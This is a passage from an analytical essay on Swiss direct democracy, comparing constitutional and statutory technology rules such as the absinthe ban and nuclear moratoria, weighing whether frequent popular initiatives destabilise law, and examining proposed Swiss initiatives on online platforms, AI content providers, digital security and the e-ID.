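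The Bundesversammlung's papers for the National Council's debate, *«Jederzeit Strom für alle (Blackout stoppen)». Volksinitiative und indirekter Gegenentwurf* (2026), include two compromises proposed by committee minorities. One would have kept the ban until the end of 2035. The government and the cantons would have had to report in 2034 on reactor technology, renewable energy and demand, and the government could have issued licences from 2036 only if the report showed that new plants were indispensable. The other would have allowed only fourth-generation reactors, a group of designs still under development, and only if their waste fell below the legal radiation limits within 500 years. The majority of the committee preferred to repeal the ban outright.

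The Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and parts of the Centre Party demanded a referendum on repealing the ban, submitting more than 131,800 signatures in October 2026, well over twice the 50,000 they needed (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). They argue that nuclear power is too expensive, leaves radioactive waste for future generations and would take money from renewables. Supporters of the repeal point to winter, when Switzerland has to import about a fifth of its electricity. An alliance of business groups and power companies adds that lifting the ban would not authorise any particular plant (World Nuclear News, *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors*, 2026).

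Swiss voters will decide on nuclear power on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. The industry association Nuklearforum Schweiz (2026) counts nine national votes directly on nuclear power since 1979, including five phase-out initiatives that voters rejected. The Swiss have voted on the subject repeatedly, whether the rule was in the constitution or in an act.

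### Absinthe

The oldest of these rules banned absinthe, a strong spirit flavoured with wormwood. The ban had no end date and lasted by far the longest. In August 1905 Jean Lanfray, a labourer in the canton of Vaud, murdered his pregnant wife and two daughters. He had drunk large amounts of wine and brandy that day, but the public blamed his two glasses of absinthe. Opponents of alcohol launched a popular initiative to ban the drink, and 63.5% of voters accepted it on 5 July 1908.

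The constitutional article banned the manufacture, import, transport and sale of absinthe throughout Switzerland. The ban extended to imitations under any name but exempted goods in transit and pharmaceutical use. It took effect in October 1910, together with a federal act that implemented it.

The scientific case for the ban weakened. Doctors had believed that thujone, a substance in wormwood, caused hallucinations and madness. Later analysis found that absinthe usually contained too little thujone to have such effects, and that heavy drinkers had mostly been suffering from the alcohol. Meanwhile, distillers in the Val-de-Travers, the valley in Neuchâtel where commercial production had begun, kept making absinthe in secret.

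The absinthe ban was removed from the constitution without a separate vote, as part of the general revision that voters approved in April 1999 and that took effect on 1 January 2000. The new constitution kept some old provisions in force until parliament could turn them into ordinary law, including a ban on hawking spirits. Absinthe didn't need this because a statute already banned it. Parliament took another five years to repeal the statutory ban, and absinthe became legal on 1 March 2005, almost 97 years after the vote to ban it.

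The constitution may not be the main reason for this delay, because France was also slow to repeal a ban made by ordinary law. France banned absinthe in 1915 and did not formally repeal the ban until 2011, although it had allowed similar drinks under other names since 1988. Its parliament could have acted at any time by simple majority. Switzerland needed a national vote, which is a lot of trouble for one spirit, and the people who cared most about it lived in a single valley. But most people in both countries probably did not care enough about absinthe to reopen the subject.

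### Did the constitution cause the delay?

The four cases contain eight separate rules, if the statutory successors count as well. The figures run to December 2026.

| Rule | Where it sat | End date | Years in force | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absinthe ban | Constitution, 1908–1999; also statute until 2005 | None | 94, from 1910 | Removed in a general revision; legal five years later |
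| Nuclear moratorium | Constitution, 1990–2000 | 10 years | 10 | Expired |
| Limit on embryos | Constitution, 1992–2015 | None | 23 | Vote 10 years after parliament's motion |
| Ban on embryo donation | Constitution since 1992; also statute since 2001 | None | 34 | No vote on lifting it |
| Ban on egg donation | Statute since 2001 | None | Almost 26 | Not lifted 4 years after parliament's motion |
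| Farming moratorium | Constitution, 2005–2010 | 5 years | 5 | Expired |
| Farming moratorium, extended | Statute since 2010 | Now end of 2030 | 16 | Extended repeatedly |
| Ban on new nuclear plants | Statute since 2018 | None | Almost 9 | Repeal passed; vote in February 2027 |

None of the three purely statutory rules has ended yet. The constitutional rules that lasted the shortest time are the two that had end dates, so an end date seems to affect how long a rule lasts more than whether it is in the constitution or a statute. But an end date also reflects what the campaigners wanted and what voters would accept. People who ask for a ten-year pause on a technology probably oppose it less strongly than people who want to ban it for good.

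The sample is far too small to estimate how much delay a constitutional rule usually causes. It also mixes very different subjects and leaves out technologies that Switzerland has regulated only by statute. Rules that parliament updated quickly and without controversy are easy to overlook because they attract little attention. A fair comparison would need a list of constitutional and statutory technical rules, with the date each became outdated, and experts would often disagree about that date.

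The cases are more useful for seeing how delay arises. The embryo limit is the only case in which the constitutional wording demonstrably contributed to the delay, and even there, ordinary politics probably accounts for most of the twelve years. In farming, parliament repeatedly extended the ban when it could have let it lapse. In the nuclear case, each side has repeatedly won majorities, and the losers have been able to force another vote.

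Part of the reason is that the optional referendum narrows the difference between changing an act and changing the constitution. If a change to an act is controversial, its opponents can usually force a popular vote, as they did with the nuclear repeal and the act on embryo testing. For changes like these, putting the rule in the constitution adds the requirement of a majority of the cantons, which the 2015 amendment easily met.

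The difference is much larger for corrections that hardly anyone opposes, because only constitutional rules need a national vote even when every expert and every party agrees that they are wrong. The old gambling limit of two francs was one such rule. The embryo limit was partly one too, since it had fallen behind safer medical practice even before the argument about testing.

An AI ban that divided the country would probably go to a national vote whether it was in an act or in the constitution. A technical figure, such as the amount of computing power above which a model needs a safety test, is more likely to need corrections that only specialists notice. Officials could correct the figure in months if it were in an ordinance, but a correction to the constitution would have to wait until parliament thought it worth a national vote.

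## Do frequent initiatives make Swiss law unstable?

Critics say that voters face more and more initiatives proposing ever more drastic changes, so people and companies can no longer rely on the law. The number has risen to about four a year this century. It is harder to tell whether the proposals have become more drastic, because there is no agreed way to measure that. Radical proposals are not new, however. Voters rejected proposals to rewrite the entire constitution in 1935 and to abolish the army in 1989.

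"Unstable" could mean that the constitution's text changes often, that new articles conflict with treaties and basic rights, or that nobody can predict the law while a vote is pending. The critics' case is weakest on frequent changes. Conflicts with treaties are a real problem, and the uncertainty around a vote sometimes is too, although the harm it does is hard to measure.

### An old complaint

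Complaints about constitutional instability are older than the modern initiative. *Direkte Demokratie und dynamische Verfassung* (Schmid 2011) recounts that in 1865 Jakob Dubs, then a member of the government, attacked "permanent revision", in which politicians would change one little article today and another tomorrow. In 1891 the law professor Carl Hilty wrote that the constitution was in a liquid state. Citizens gained the right to propose individual amendments shortly afterwards, so he can only have meant changes proposed by parliament.

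The Neue Zürcher Zeitung, the leading newspaper of the Liberals who then dominated federal politics, campaigned against the new right of initiative in 1891. It objected that parliament could not change the wording of a citizens' text, and it had earlier dismissed such texts as the work of a few politicians in a back room. It also feared that Catholics or French speakers might resort to violence if a national majority kept overruling them. Michel (2021), in *Wer soll König und Herr im Lande sein?*, concludes that the Liberals were mainly defending their own power. That is a good reason to distrust their motives, but it does not show that their objections were wrong.

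In 1893, as part of this dispute, Numa Droz divided Swiss history since 1848 into periods of parliamentary rule, democracy (from 1874) and demagogy (from 1891). He considered a constitution sacred, so an instrument for changing it at any time was bound to alarm him.

When the Swiss government proposed a new constitution in 1995, it argued that initiatives bypass the usual political filters, weaken the authorities and distract them from more important tasks. Its draft would have doubled the number of signatures required for both initiatives and referendums, according to Swissvotes.

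Business groups criticised initiatives more loudly after voters accepted the immigration initiative in February 2014. Less than three weeks later, economiesuisse urged voters in *Arrêtons de faire des expérimentations* (2014) to "stop experimenting" and reject a minimum wage of 22 francs an hour. In April the business magazine Bilan reported that the number of initiatives alarmed employers. Economiesuisse's *Rapport annuel 2013/2014* (2014) describes three of the year's votes as serious risks to the economy, though voters had rejected two of the three proposals by large majorities.

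Adler and Rühli, of the free-market think tank Avenir Suisse, noted that parliament had implemented hardly any of the recent successful initiatives as their sponsors wanted. They argued that voters who come to expect this will support radical texts more carelessly, and that initiatives will then create increasing "institutional uncertainty". On this view, mild implementation reduces tension after one vote but makes the next one riskier. The argument is plausible, but voters have since rejected the SVP's stricter proposals on deportation and immigration, even though they had seen parliament soften earlier articles.

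The latest prominent critic is Sergio Ermotti, the chief executive of the bank UBS, who said in January 2026 that it could be "too easy" to trigger a national vote.

### How often does the text change?

The current constitution took effect on 1 January 2000. By the end of November 2026, voters and cantons had approved 41 amendments to it.

| Origin | Amendments approved | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, without an initiative | Courts (2000); dioceses, limit on federal debt (2001); popular rights (2003); financial equalisation between cantons, federal taxes (2004); education (2006); tax for disability insurance, abolition of the general popular initiative, aviation (2009); research on humans (2010); embryos (2015); naturalisation, roads (2017); federal taxes (2018); tax for pensions (2022); minimum tax on large companies (2023); property tax on second homes (2025) | 18 |
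| Parliament's direct counter-proposals | Complementary medicine (2009); gambling, music education (2012); railways, primary medical care (2014); food security (2017); cycle paths (2018); cash (2026) | 8 |
| Popular initiatives | From UN membership (2002) to fireworks (2026) | 15 |

Parliament drafted 26 of the 41 amendments (63%), and initiative committees drafted the other 15 (37%). But these shares understate the influence of initiatives, because parliament wrote eight of its 26 amendments in response to initiatives. Without initiatives, there would probably have been about 18 amendments.

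The total is about 1.5 amendments a year. That is somewhat more than the 1.1 or so a year under the previous constitution of 1874, which had been partially amended 140 times by 1996, according to government figures quoted by Schmid. But the pace has not increased since 2000. Voters approved 16 amendments in the first decade, 16 in the second and nine in the almost seven years since.

The critics are right that initiatives now play a much larger part in changing the constitution, even though most initiatives fail. Under the old constitution, they produced less than a tenth of all amendments.

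This count is only a rough measure of stability, because it gives the article on cycle paths the same weight as the reform of the courts. It also excludes federal acts, which parliament changes much more often. A shopkeeper in Bern is more likely to notice a new rule on food labelling than most of the amendments in the table.

Frequent amendment also seems to have left the basic structure of the state intact. Reich notes that the constitution of 1999 incorporated about 150 earlier revisions without radically changing that structure. Swiss citizens also revere their constitution less than people in many other countries do. They treat it "less like an icon, and more like a tool", according to the American writer Gregory Fossedal, whom Schmid quotes.

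### Conflicts with treaties and basic rights

A single article can cause serious legal uncertainty if it contradicts a treaty. Moeckli names three accepted initiatives that do so: the ban on minarets, automatic deportation and the immigration article. That is one in five of the initiatives accepted since 2000.

If a Muslim congregation applied for permission to build a minaret, its lawyer could not confidently predict the result. The constitution clearly forbids minarets, and in 2010 the government said that a newer, directly applicable article like this one overrides older treaties. But other lawyers conclude from Article 190, which binds courts to treaties, that the European Convention on Human Rights should prevail. The Federal Supreme Court leaned towards this second view in 2012, but only in a remark that was not needed to decide the case.

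The government also argued that voters instruct it to withdraw from a treaty when they approve an initiative clearly meant to break that treaty. Moeckli doubts that most supporters of the minaret ban intended to violate the human rights convention, or even accepted that the ban would violate it. The government itself thought that leaving the convention was politically unrealistic.

His own solution is to let courts weigh the rules case by case and give priority to fundamental rights, wherever they are written. The human rights convention would then override the minaret ban, but the constitution's fundamental rights would override, for example, an agreement with a foreign police force. This would protect individuals well but do less for predictability, since people would often have to wait for a ruling to know which rule applied.

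Some rejected initiatives raised similar problems. In 2015, for example, voters rejected an initiative for a retroactive inheritance tax. Such a tax is hard to reconcile with the principle that a law should not cover events from before it existed.

These conflicts are the critics' strongest evidence. They arise because parliament has few grounds for invalidating an initiative, and they have little to do with how often Switzerland votes. One initiative every ten years that caused a serious conflict would create more legal uncertainty than five a year on cycle paths and pensions.

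### Uncertainty before and after a vote

An initiative can cause trouble before the vote, because companies and families have to plan for both results. The SVP's 2026 population cap, for example, was meant to keep the number of residents below 10 million, when the country had 9.1 million. Above 9.5 million, the authorities would have had to suspend the right to asylum and to family reunification, according to Social Europe's *Switzerland Votes Down a Xenophobic Initiative* (2026). People with provisional admission, a status for those the authorities cannot send home, would have lost any prospect of a permit or citizenship.

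Family reunification is also part of the free movement agreement with the European Union. The government warned that the initiative would therefore have ended all of Switzerland's bilateral agreements with the EU. A Basel exporter that relied on French commuters and European customers had good reason to worry about both. In the spring of 2026 the vote looked close, according to *Switzerland's referendum habit* (2026), a Financial Times article on Swissinfo.

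On 14 June, 55% of voters rejected the cap. That removed the immediate danger but did little to settle the question. The margin was smaller than in 2020, when voters refused to end free movement, and the law sets no waiting period before another attempt. Switzerland will also vote on a new package of agreements with the EU, possibly in 2027, and the result is uncertain.

Rejected initiatives may also have lasting effects. In November 2025 voters clearly rejected the Young Socialists' proposal for a 50% tax on very large inheritances. Swissinfo reports that the campaign prompted many wealthy people to leave the country. The article gives no figures, and some of them might have moved anyway, but people with large fortunes had an obvious reason to leave before the vote.

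Researchers have better evidence about what happens after voters unexpectedly approve an initiative. In a 2018 paper, Andreas Dibiasi and colleagues at the KOF research institute in Zurich studied how political uncertainty affected investment after the 2014 immigration vote. They found that the uncertainty led firms to cut back planned investments that would have been hard to reverse. Economists would expect this, because a company has more reason to wait before building a factory it cannot resell than before buying office furniture.

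The wait can be long. Eleven months after the vote, economiesuisse's president said that nobody yet knew what it would finally mean for Switzerland (Karrer (2015), in *Limiter l’immigration, mais pas la prospérité*). Parliament took almost two more years to pass the implementing act. In the meantime, the SVP's enforcement initiative on deportation was heading for a vote, and economiesuisse's *Acheter le peuple?* argued that the initiative damaged Switzerland's reputation for legal certainty.

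The KOF study covers one exceptional vote, so it does not measure the total cost of initiatives. Most initiatives threaten nothing as important as the EU agreements. Researchers also cannot observe how Switzerland would have fared without initiatives. Sudden policy changes also happen in countries where citizens have no right of initiative. Britain's decision to leave the EU, for example, created years of uncertainty.

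### The neutrality vote

On 27 September 2026 voters had the chance to make an important policy more predictable by fixing it in the constitution, and they declined. The neutrality initiative would have declared Switzerland's neutrality "perpetual and armed". Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) summarises its main rules:

- Switzerland could not join a military alliance or cooperate with one unless it was under attack or an attack was imminent.
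- It could not take part in military conflicts between other countries.
- It could not impose sanctions on countries at war, except for United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

For example, the text would have ruled out joining European sanctions against Russia like those Switzerland adopted in 2022, because the United Nations had not imposed them.

The initiative failed, with 70.1% voting against it and no canton approving it. On the same day, 72.5% voted against an initiative on food security, and turnout was about 47%, according to Le News. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the vote was not against neutrality. Switzerland would stay neutral and out of military alliances, but the government could still decide on sanctions case by case.

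Cassis had opposed the initiative and naturally read the result as support for his policy, but several newspapers agreed with him. Le Temps interpreted the vote as a wish to give the government room to adapt neutrality to the international situation. La Regione welcomed the result because neutrality would not become a rigid doctrine. Some voters may simply have distrusted the initiative's backers, but the result left neutrality a flexible practice, without detailed rules in the constitution.

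A constitutional amendment can make policy more stable, though critics of frequent initiatives tend to assume that more amendments mean less stable law. The neutrality initiative, for example, was meant to make policy more fixed. If it had passed and a crisis had later made its rules unworkable, the country would have needed another national vote to change them.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of initiatives usually begin by pointing out that only about one in ten succeeds. Voters have even refused benefits for themselves. In 2012 they rejected six weeks of holiday for everyone, which would have cost small and medium-sized companies more than 6 billion francs a year, according to an estimate in economiesuisse's *2012 : Non aux initiatives populaires qui menacent la place économique*. This record is a good answer to the fear that voters will accept anything, but it is less useful to a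 company planning for a close vote, because the average success rate is a poor guide to an initiative that half the country supports.

Defenders also say that initiatives raise subjects that parliament neglects. According to Michel, initiatives can give discontent an outlet, serve as a bargaining chip, raise new topics and mobilise a party's supporters. Hans-Peter Schaub, a political scientist at the University of Bern, thinks other countries could treat Swiss votes as an early warning system. The Swiss were arguing about immigration and European integration long before Britain's 2016 referendum.

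Adler and Rühli reply that governing parties have turned the initiative into a marketing tool. They have a point, since the SVP sits in the government and hardly needs help to be heard. But they are wrong to suggest that this departs from the initiative's original purpose. The Catholic conservatives who campaigned for it in 1891 already had seats in parliament and hoped it would increase their influence.

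Theodor Curti, a journalist and member of parliament who did more than anyone else to promote the initiative in the 1880s, offered the most ambitious defence. He thought that small, regular amendments would prevent large ruptures. In the newspaper Züricher Post, from which Schmid has collected his arguments, Curti wrote that no sensible person waits to repair a house until all of it is close to collapse. He argued that complete revisions of a constitution try to solve too many problems at once, so they leave much unfinished and stir up every political quarrel together. He also thought that if politicians treat the constitution as sacred, demands build up until they burst out.

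Curti expected that the new initiative would make complete revisions unnecessary, and he was partly right. The constitution of 1848 lasted 26 years, but its successor remained in force for 125, which Hafner calls surprising in *Die neue Bundesverfassung im Kontext der Verfassungen, Entwürfe und Reformversuche seit 1798*. According to the Parlamentsdienste, only one initiative for a complete revision has collected enough signatures since 1891. More than 70% of voters rejected it in 1935, and later attempts in 1941, 2002 and 2022 never reached a vote. The revision of 1999 mostly tidied up the existing law.

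This history is compatible with Curti's theory but doesn't prove it, because Switzerland is only one country and much else changed at the same time. The first constitution governed a young state that had just fought a civil war. Later, the main parties governed together, which probably did at least as much to prevent ruptures.

### Would the proposed reforms help?

Adler and Rühli would raise the number of signatures an initiative needs to 210,000, or 4% of the electorate. In 2013 Jean-Daniel Gerber, a former state secretary, suggested either requiring 200,000 or cutting the time to collect signatures from 18 months to nine. In February 1997 a National Council committee clearly rejected higher numbers (Hirter, in *Reform der Volksrechte*), and parliament later refused an increase to 150,000. Doubling the requirement in 1977 did not reduce the number of initiatives in the following years.

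A much higher signature requirement would probably stop some initiatives now, but perhaps the wrong ones. A retired politician told the Financial Times that, as a saying goes, a million francs can buy 100,000 signatures. At that price, 210,000 would cost 2.1 million francs, which a large party or a wealthy donor could afford. The fireworks campaign, which used all the time allowed, would have fallen well short. In *Initiatives populaires lancées d'année en année depuis 2007*, Bühlmann noted in 2012 that successful initiatives had mostly come from citizens' committees with fairly specific demands. The initiatives that threatened the EU agreements came from the SVP, the party best able to collect more signatures.

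Parliament, by contrast, signalled in 2026 that it would allow trials of electronic signature collection, which would make collecting easier. Electronic collection could also reduce forgery, a growing concern since police searched several signature-collecting companies in January 2026.

Adler and Rühli also propose that the Federal Chancellery decide whether an initiative is valid before campaigners collect signatures. This would be fairer to campaigners, who would no longer risk working for 18 months on a text that parliament then strikes down. But the Chancellery would apply the same narrow rules, which neither the minaret ban nor the immigration initiative broke, so an earlier check would prevent few conflicts unless voters also approved stricter limits.

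In 2011 the government suggested such a limit, which would have required initiatives to respect the core of fundamental rights, the part that the state may never restrict. Parliament could then have struck down an initiative for forced marriage or the death penalty. Moeckli points out that even this modest proposal lacked political support and would not have stopped the initiatives that actually caused problems. He also opposes new limits on content because a conflict with a treaty is easier to judge in a real case than from an abstract text.

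Adler and Rühli want every implementing law to go to a vote, even if citizens don't demand one, so that nobody can accuse parliament of ignoring the people. This would make the law more legitimate, and voters could say directly whether they accepted, for instance, a hardship clause for deportation. It would not necessarily make the law more stable. If voters rejected it, parliament would have to start again, and companies would wait even longer. The proposal would work better with a rule for what happens after a rejection, such as a temporary ordinance.

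Avenir Suisse also wants a statute initiative, which would let 105,000 citizens, or 2% of the electorate, propose an ordinary law. This is more promising when combined with the higher signature requirement it wants for constitutional amendments. Campaigners would then need half as many signatures for a law as for an amendment, which would give them a reason to choose a text that parliament can correct. The old objection about protecting small cantons would remain.

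Their last proposal, a single measure on each voting day, looks impractical. In 2026, voters decided on eight initiatives over four voting days. With one measure per voting day, those eight would have taken two years, without counting any referendums. A waiting period for repeated proposals, which the journalist Fabio Pontiggia suggested in 1990, would target uncertainty more directly. It would have kept the SVP from reopening free movement for some years, but it would also have blocked people whose case had become stronger in the meantime.

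Faster decisions might help more than any of these. If a proposal threatens an important treaty, a vote after one year does less damage than a vote after four. In March 2000, 70% of voters and every canton rejected a proposal to speed up the procedure. Many feared, reasonably, that parliament would no longer have time to negotiate a counter-proposal.

### Frequent amendments and stubborn articles

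The Swiss constitution can be amended at any time, with no waiting periods, according to Swiss Parliament's *Faktenblatt Verfassungsgebung*. In the 1830s, by contrast, most of the new cantonal constitutions banned amendments for three to twelve years to give the new order time to take hold.

A particular article can still be hard to correct, despite 41 amendments in 27 years. Even a small or technical change needs a double majority, and somebody has to want it enough to start the process.

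New articles usually have such supporters, because they could not reach the ballot without them, but old articles often do not. The people who fought for a rule may still defend it, while those who would benefit from a correction may be few or unaware that the rule affects them. Members of parliament have little to gain from reopening an old argument over a detail. Voters have not repealed any article they have adopted by initiative since 2000.

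A rule can remain stable even when the constitution is amended often. The limit on embryos stayed in place between 2006 and 2014, while voters approved 17 other amendments, on subjects from aviation to music education.

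## Which AI rules are being proposed for constitutions?

Swiss campaigners have not launched a popular initiative devoted to AI safety, judging by official notices up to November 2026. The closest is the Internet Initiative, which would make the companies behind chatbots and image generators partly responsible for harmful content. Another pending initiative concerns digital security, and a third would restrict what the state can do with electronic identities. Parliament also wants a constitutional article on digitalisation. The government is preparing ordinary laws on many of the same subjects.

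### The Internet Initiative

Entrepreneur Guido Fluri's foundation launched the Internet Initiative in March 2026. Politicians from six parties, from the SVP to the Greens, support it, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. Fluri also submitted an initiative in 2014, for a 500-million-franc fund for people whom the authorities had placed in homes or on farms as children, often by force. In response, Parliament passed an act providing 300 million francs, and the initiative's committee withdrew it.

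The new Article 93a would have three paragraphs and follow the constitution's article on radio and television. The official German text is in the campaign's signature sheet, *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (Internet-Initiative, 2026).

The first paragraph requires the federal government to legislate on the protection of fundamental rights and democratic decision-making "in the digital space". This competence article is the broadest part of the text, and it doesn't define the digital space. Parliament could plausibly use it to regulate learning software in schools or face recognition by the police, which are now mainly cantonal matters. It would be a weaker basis for a rule against AI systems that help people make biological weapons, because that danger has little to do with rights online or democracy. Parliament would probably base such a rule on powers it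 already has.

The second paragraph requires the federal government to regulate providers of communication platforms and search engines, as well as providers that generate content with automated or AI-based systems. It sets out four duties that the government must impose on them.

| Duty | Example for an AI company | What parliament would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people from violations of their fundamental rights | Stop an image generator from undressing a real person in a photo | Which rights count against a private company |
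| Prevent the spread of content that contains sexualised violence, or incites or glorifies violence | Refuse to write a call for an attack on a mosque | Whether films, novels and news reports are exempt |
| Limit systemic risks of manipulation of democratic decisions, especially through disinformation or algorithmic amplification | Notice that one customer is writing thousands of fake readers' letters before a vote | What counts as systemic, and what as disinformation |
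| Protect the population from cybercrime | Refuse to write a fraudulent email in a bank's name | How much a company must find out about its customers |

Companies would have to limit manipulation, but they would have a stricter duty to prevent the spread of violent content. No large platform can prevent all of it, and one that tried would have to filter posts before anyone saw them. Read literally, the ban on content that "contains" sexualised violence would also cover a film about a rape trial, though Parliament would surely make exceptions.

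The description of AI providers is also loose. It clearly covers a company that runs a chatbot, and it seems to cover a local newspaper that uses AI to write football reports, since the paper generates content with an AI-based system. A company that publishes a model for others to download and run on their own computers might not be covered, because its users generate the content. The text sets no minimum company size, so a start-up with two employees would have the same constitutional duties as Google unless parliament made a distinction.

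The third paragraph requires providers to examine reports of violations free of charge, take the necessary countermeasures and report publicly on what they did. The federal government regulates the procedures and the supervision. The requirements for providers are the only part of the article that addresses companies directly, but they would probably still have to wait for an implementing law. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude image of herself the day after the vote and reports it to the company whose software produced it. The company would have to examine whether it had violated its duties under the second paragraph. But that paragraph only tells the federal government to impose duties, so the company would have none to violate until parliament acts.

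Parliament would also be under little legal pressure to act, because Article 93a has no transitional clause setting a deadline or a fallback if parliament is slow. By contrast, the fireworks article has a two-year deadline, and the cap on second homes made new permits void until implementing rules took effect. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that the campaigners want companies to analyse the risks of their services and face consequences if they breach their duties, but the initiative's text mentions neither risk analysis nor penalties. A parliament that disliked the initiative could pass an act with a complaints form, an annual report and small fines, and claim to have done what voters wanted.

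The short text also has an advantage. Apart from its list of companies and duties, it leaves nearly every decision to statute, including definitions, thresholds and sanctions, so parliament could correct most mistakes without another national vote. The list is the part most likely to become outdated. Naming platforms, search engines and AI systems that generate content makes sense in 2026, but an AI agent that books flights or moves money for its user does harm mainly through its actions. Parliament could still regulate agents under its other powers, but the constitutional duties would cover them only if "content" is interpreted broadly enough to include those actions.

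The initiative would do little about the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most. Article 93a would impose no duty on a company that trained a model capable of serious cyberattacks, tested it carelessly and used it internally, as long as the model produced no content for the public. The duty concerning cybercrime comes closest to addressing these dangers, since it could require safeguards against criminal users. Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Chancellery published Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists AI development among the activities affected but files the proposal under content moderation, which seems right.

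### Is a constitutional article needed for this?

Most of the initiative probably doesn't require a constitutional amendment, because existing federal powers over telecommunications and private business already reach these companies. In October 2025 the government opened a consultation on an act for large communication platforms and search engines, defined as those that at least a tenth of the population uses every month. The draft would, for example, require them to let users report certain kinds of illegal content and to explain why they removed a post. It is narrower than the initiative because it doesn't cover companies merely for offering a chatbot.

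One objection raised in the consultation applies more strongly to the initiative than to the act. The Piratenpartei (2026), a small party focused on digital rights, accepted that the act could strengthen users' rights under certain conditions. But it criticised the government for ignoring the constitution's article on media freedom, which in the party's view also protects communication platforms. If the party is right, Article 93a would add a duty to suppress certain content to a constitution that already protects the platforms carrying it. Both articles would have the same rank, and parliament would have to decide how far to restrict each.

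Supporters can reply that parliament has had these powers for years and has been slow to use them. An initiative gives it a reason to hurry, and it could easily base an indirect counter-proposal on the draft act by extending the act to AI providers. Fluri's committee would then face the same choice as in 2016, when parliament offered less than the committee had demanded but offered it immediately.

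### The digital security initiative

The association Swiss Digital Pact submitted its text to the Federal Chancellery on 12 May 2026, and the Chancellery published it on 2 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Chancellery released preliminary examination of initiative* (2026). The new Article 57a would come directly after the constitution's general article on security. The campaigners have until 2 December 2027 to collect signatures.

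Swiss IT Magazine's *Neue Initiative fordert mehr digitale Sicherheit für die Schweiz* says the proposed constitutional article would give the federal government six new duties. They include setting security rules for private and public bodies, protecting data and infrastructure, protecting personal data and people's "digital integrity", and teaching the population more about data. Gérald Vernez, the association's president, wants the law to recognise digital security as a central task of the state. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss people’s initiative calls for digital security* reports that the government would also have to guarantee that the rules work in practice.

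These duties fall on the federal government. A hospital with badly protected patient records would violate whatever act or ordinance parliament or the government issued under Article 57a, not the article itself. The article therefore depends even more on statute than the Internet Initiative, which at least names the companies and the harms.

Security rules for all private and public bodies could apply to AI systems, for instance by requiring a hospital to protect a diagnostic model against tampering. They might also require AI companies to protect their models from theft, which matters for safety because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. But coverage of the initiative has focused on infrastructure, data and education. The database entry lists telecoms, cloud services and network hardware among the affected activities, but not AI development.

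The government is already working on much of this. On 25 September 2026 it ordered a bill for a cybersecurity act by June 2027, six months before the campaigners must submit their signatures. According to the Conseil fédéral (2026), the act would impose binding requirements on manufacturers, importers and sellers of software and hardware, and ban the distribution of unsafe products. Cloud and hosting companies would have special duties. The government will model the act on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, and it wants a single act so that it has to amend only one law when technology or European rules change.

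A separate bill would amend the Telecommunications Act to add protection against cyber threats. The draft, published by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), is based on three existing articles of the constitution, including those on telecommunications and consumer protection. Parliament therefore does not need Article 57a to regulate telecoms security. The case for new constitutional text is stronger for the duty to educate the public, because the cantons are mainly responsible for schools, and for security rules that cantonal authorities would have to follow.

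Elsewhere, the initiative's Article 57a would add an obligation for the government to act, whereas a competence article that merely permits action lets it do nothing. Swiss courts could not enforce that obligation against parliament, but campaigners could cite it in every budget debate. Whether this is worth a constitutional amendment depends on how often parliament would otherwise neglect the subject, and in 2026 it was not neglecting it.

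### Limits on the electronic identity

The newest of the digital initiatives is also the most specific. In September 2025, voters narrowly approved an act introducing a state electronic identity, known as the e-ID, which people will keep in a digital wallet on their phones. On 17 November 2026, opponents launched an initiative to limit its use. Inside IT's *Volksinitiative will Freiwilligkeit der E-ID absichern* (2026) lists its main rules:

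- Access to goods and services must not depend exclusively on an e-ID, and people without one must not suffer any disadvantage.
- Federal and cantonal wallets may only manage proofs of identity.
- Nobody may use these wallets for payments, or to control or monitor people's behaviour.

Before the 2025 vote, the government promised that the e-ID would be voluntary, and its digital strategy, Bundeskanzlei's *Strategie «Digitale Schweiz 2026»*, repeats this promise. But the voting booklet explained that parliament could make the e-ID compulsory by amending the act. One of the campaign's leaders said he trusted the government but wanted the promise to hold for decades, according to La Télé's *Les opposants à l’e-ID lancent une initiative pour encadrer le numérique* (2026).

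This is the purest argument for entrenchment among the current proposals. The campaigners fear that a later parliament will change the law once people depend on the system, though they do not claim that the present law is bad in this respect. Their fear is reasonable for state surveillance tools, because a government can introduce one for a harmless purpose and extend it later.

The ban on payments is harder to justify as part of a constitution. It would stop the state from building surveillance into people's purchases, but it would also stop a canton from letting residents pay for a parking permit in the same app they use to prove their address. If most people later wanted that, parliament could not allow it by statute without openly contradicting the constitution.

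The double majority may be less of an obstacle for these campaigners than for most. The e-ID passed in 2025 with only 50.39% of the vote and the support of just eight cantons, which was enough because a federal act does not need a majority of cantons. The campaigners' ideas are evidently popular in many of the other cantons, though people who voted against the e-ID do not necessarily want these particular limits in the constitution.

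The e-ID initiative doesn't regulate AI, but a campaign against police face recognition could use the same form, a short ban addressed to the authorities. The e-ID campaigners have until 17 May 2028 to collect their signatures.

### Why is there no AI safety initiative?

Recent Swiss initiatives cover a wide range of subjects. SwissCommunity's notices from 2025 and 2026 include initiatives on rents, parental leave, lobbying, refugee aid, purchasing power and the recognition of Palestine. In spring 2026 campaigners launched others on bees, the growth of federal staff costs and a fighter jet. *Nein zum F-35* (Association citoyen.ne.s NON aux F-35, 2026) would forbid the government to buy F-35s and would expire on 1 January 2040. Since campaigners can propose a constitutional article about one model of aircraft, they can also propose one about AI.

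One possible explanation is that the companies that train the most capable models have their headquarters in the United States and China, so a Swiss rule on training and testing would apply to them only if they wanted access to the Swiss market or did the work in Switzerland. Harmful content and electronic identities affect Swiss residents more directly, and volunteers can explain them to strangers at a railway station. Voters' interest in technology does not guarantee signatures either. An initiative to make the Swiss National Bank hold part of its reserves in Bitcoin lapsed on 30 June 2026 because the campaigners had not submitted enough signatures, according to the Bundeskanzlei's *Für eine finanziell starke, souveräne und verantwortungsvolle Schweiz* (2026).

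### The government's route: a treaty and ordinary laws

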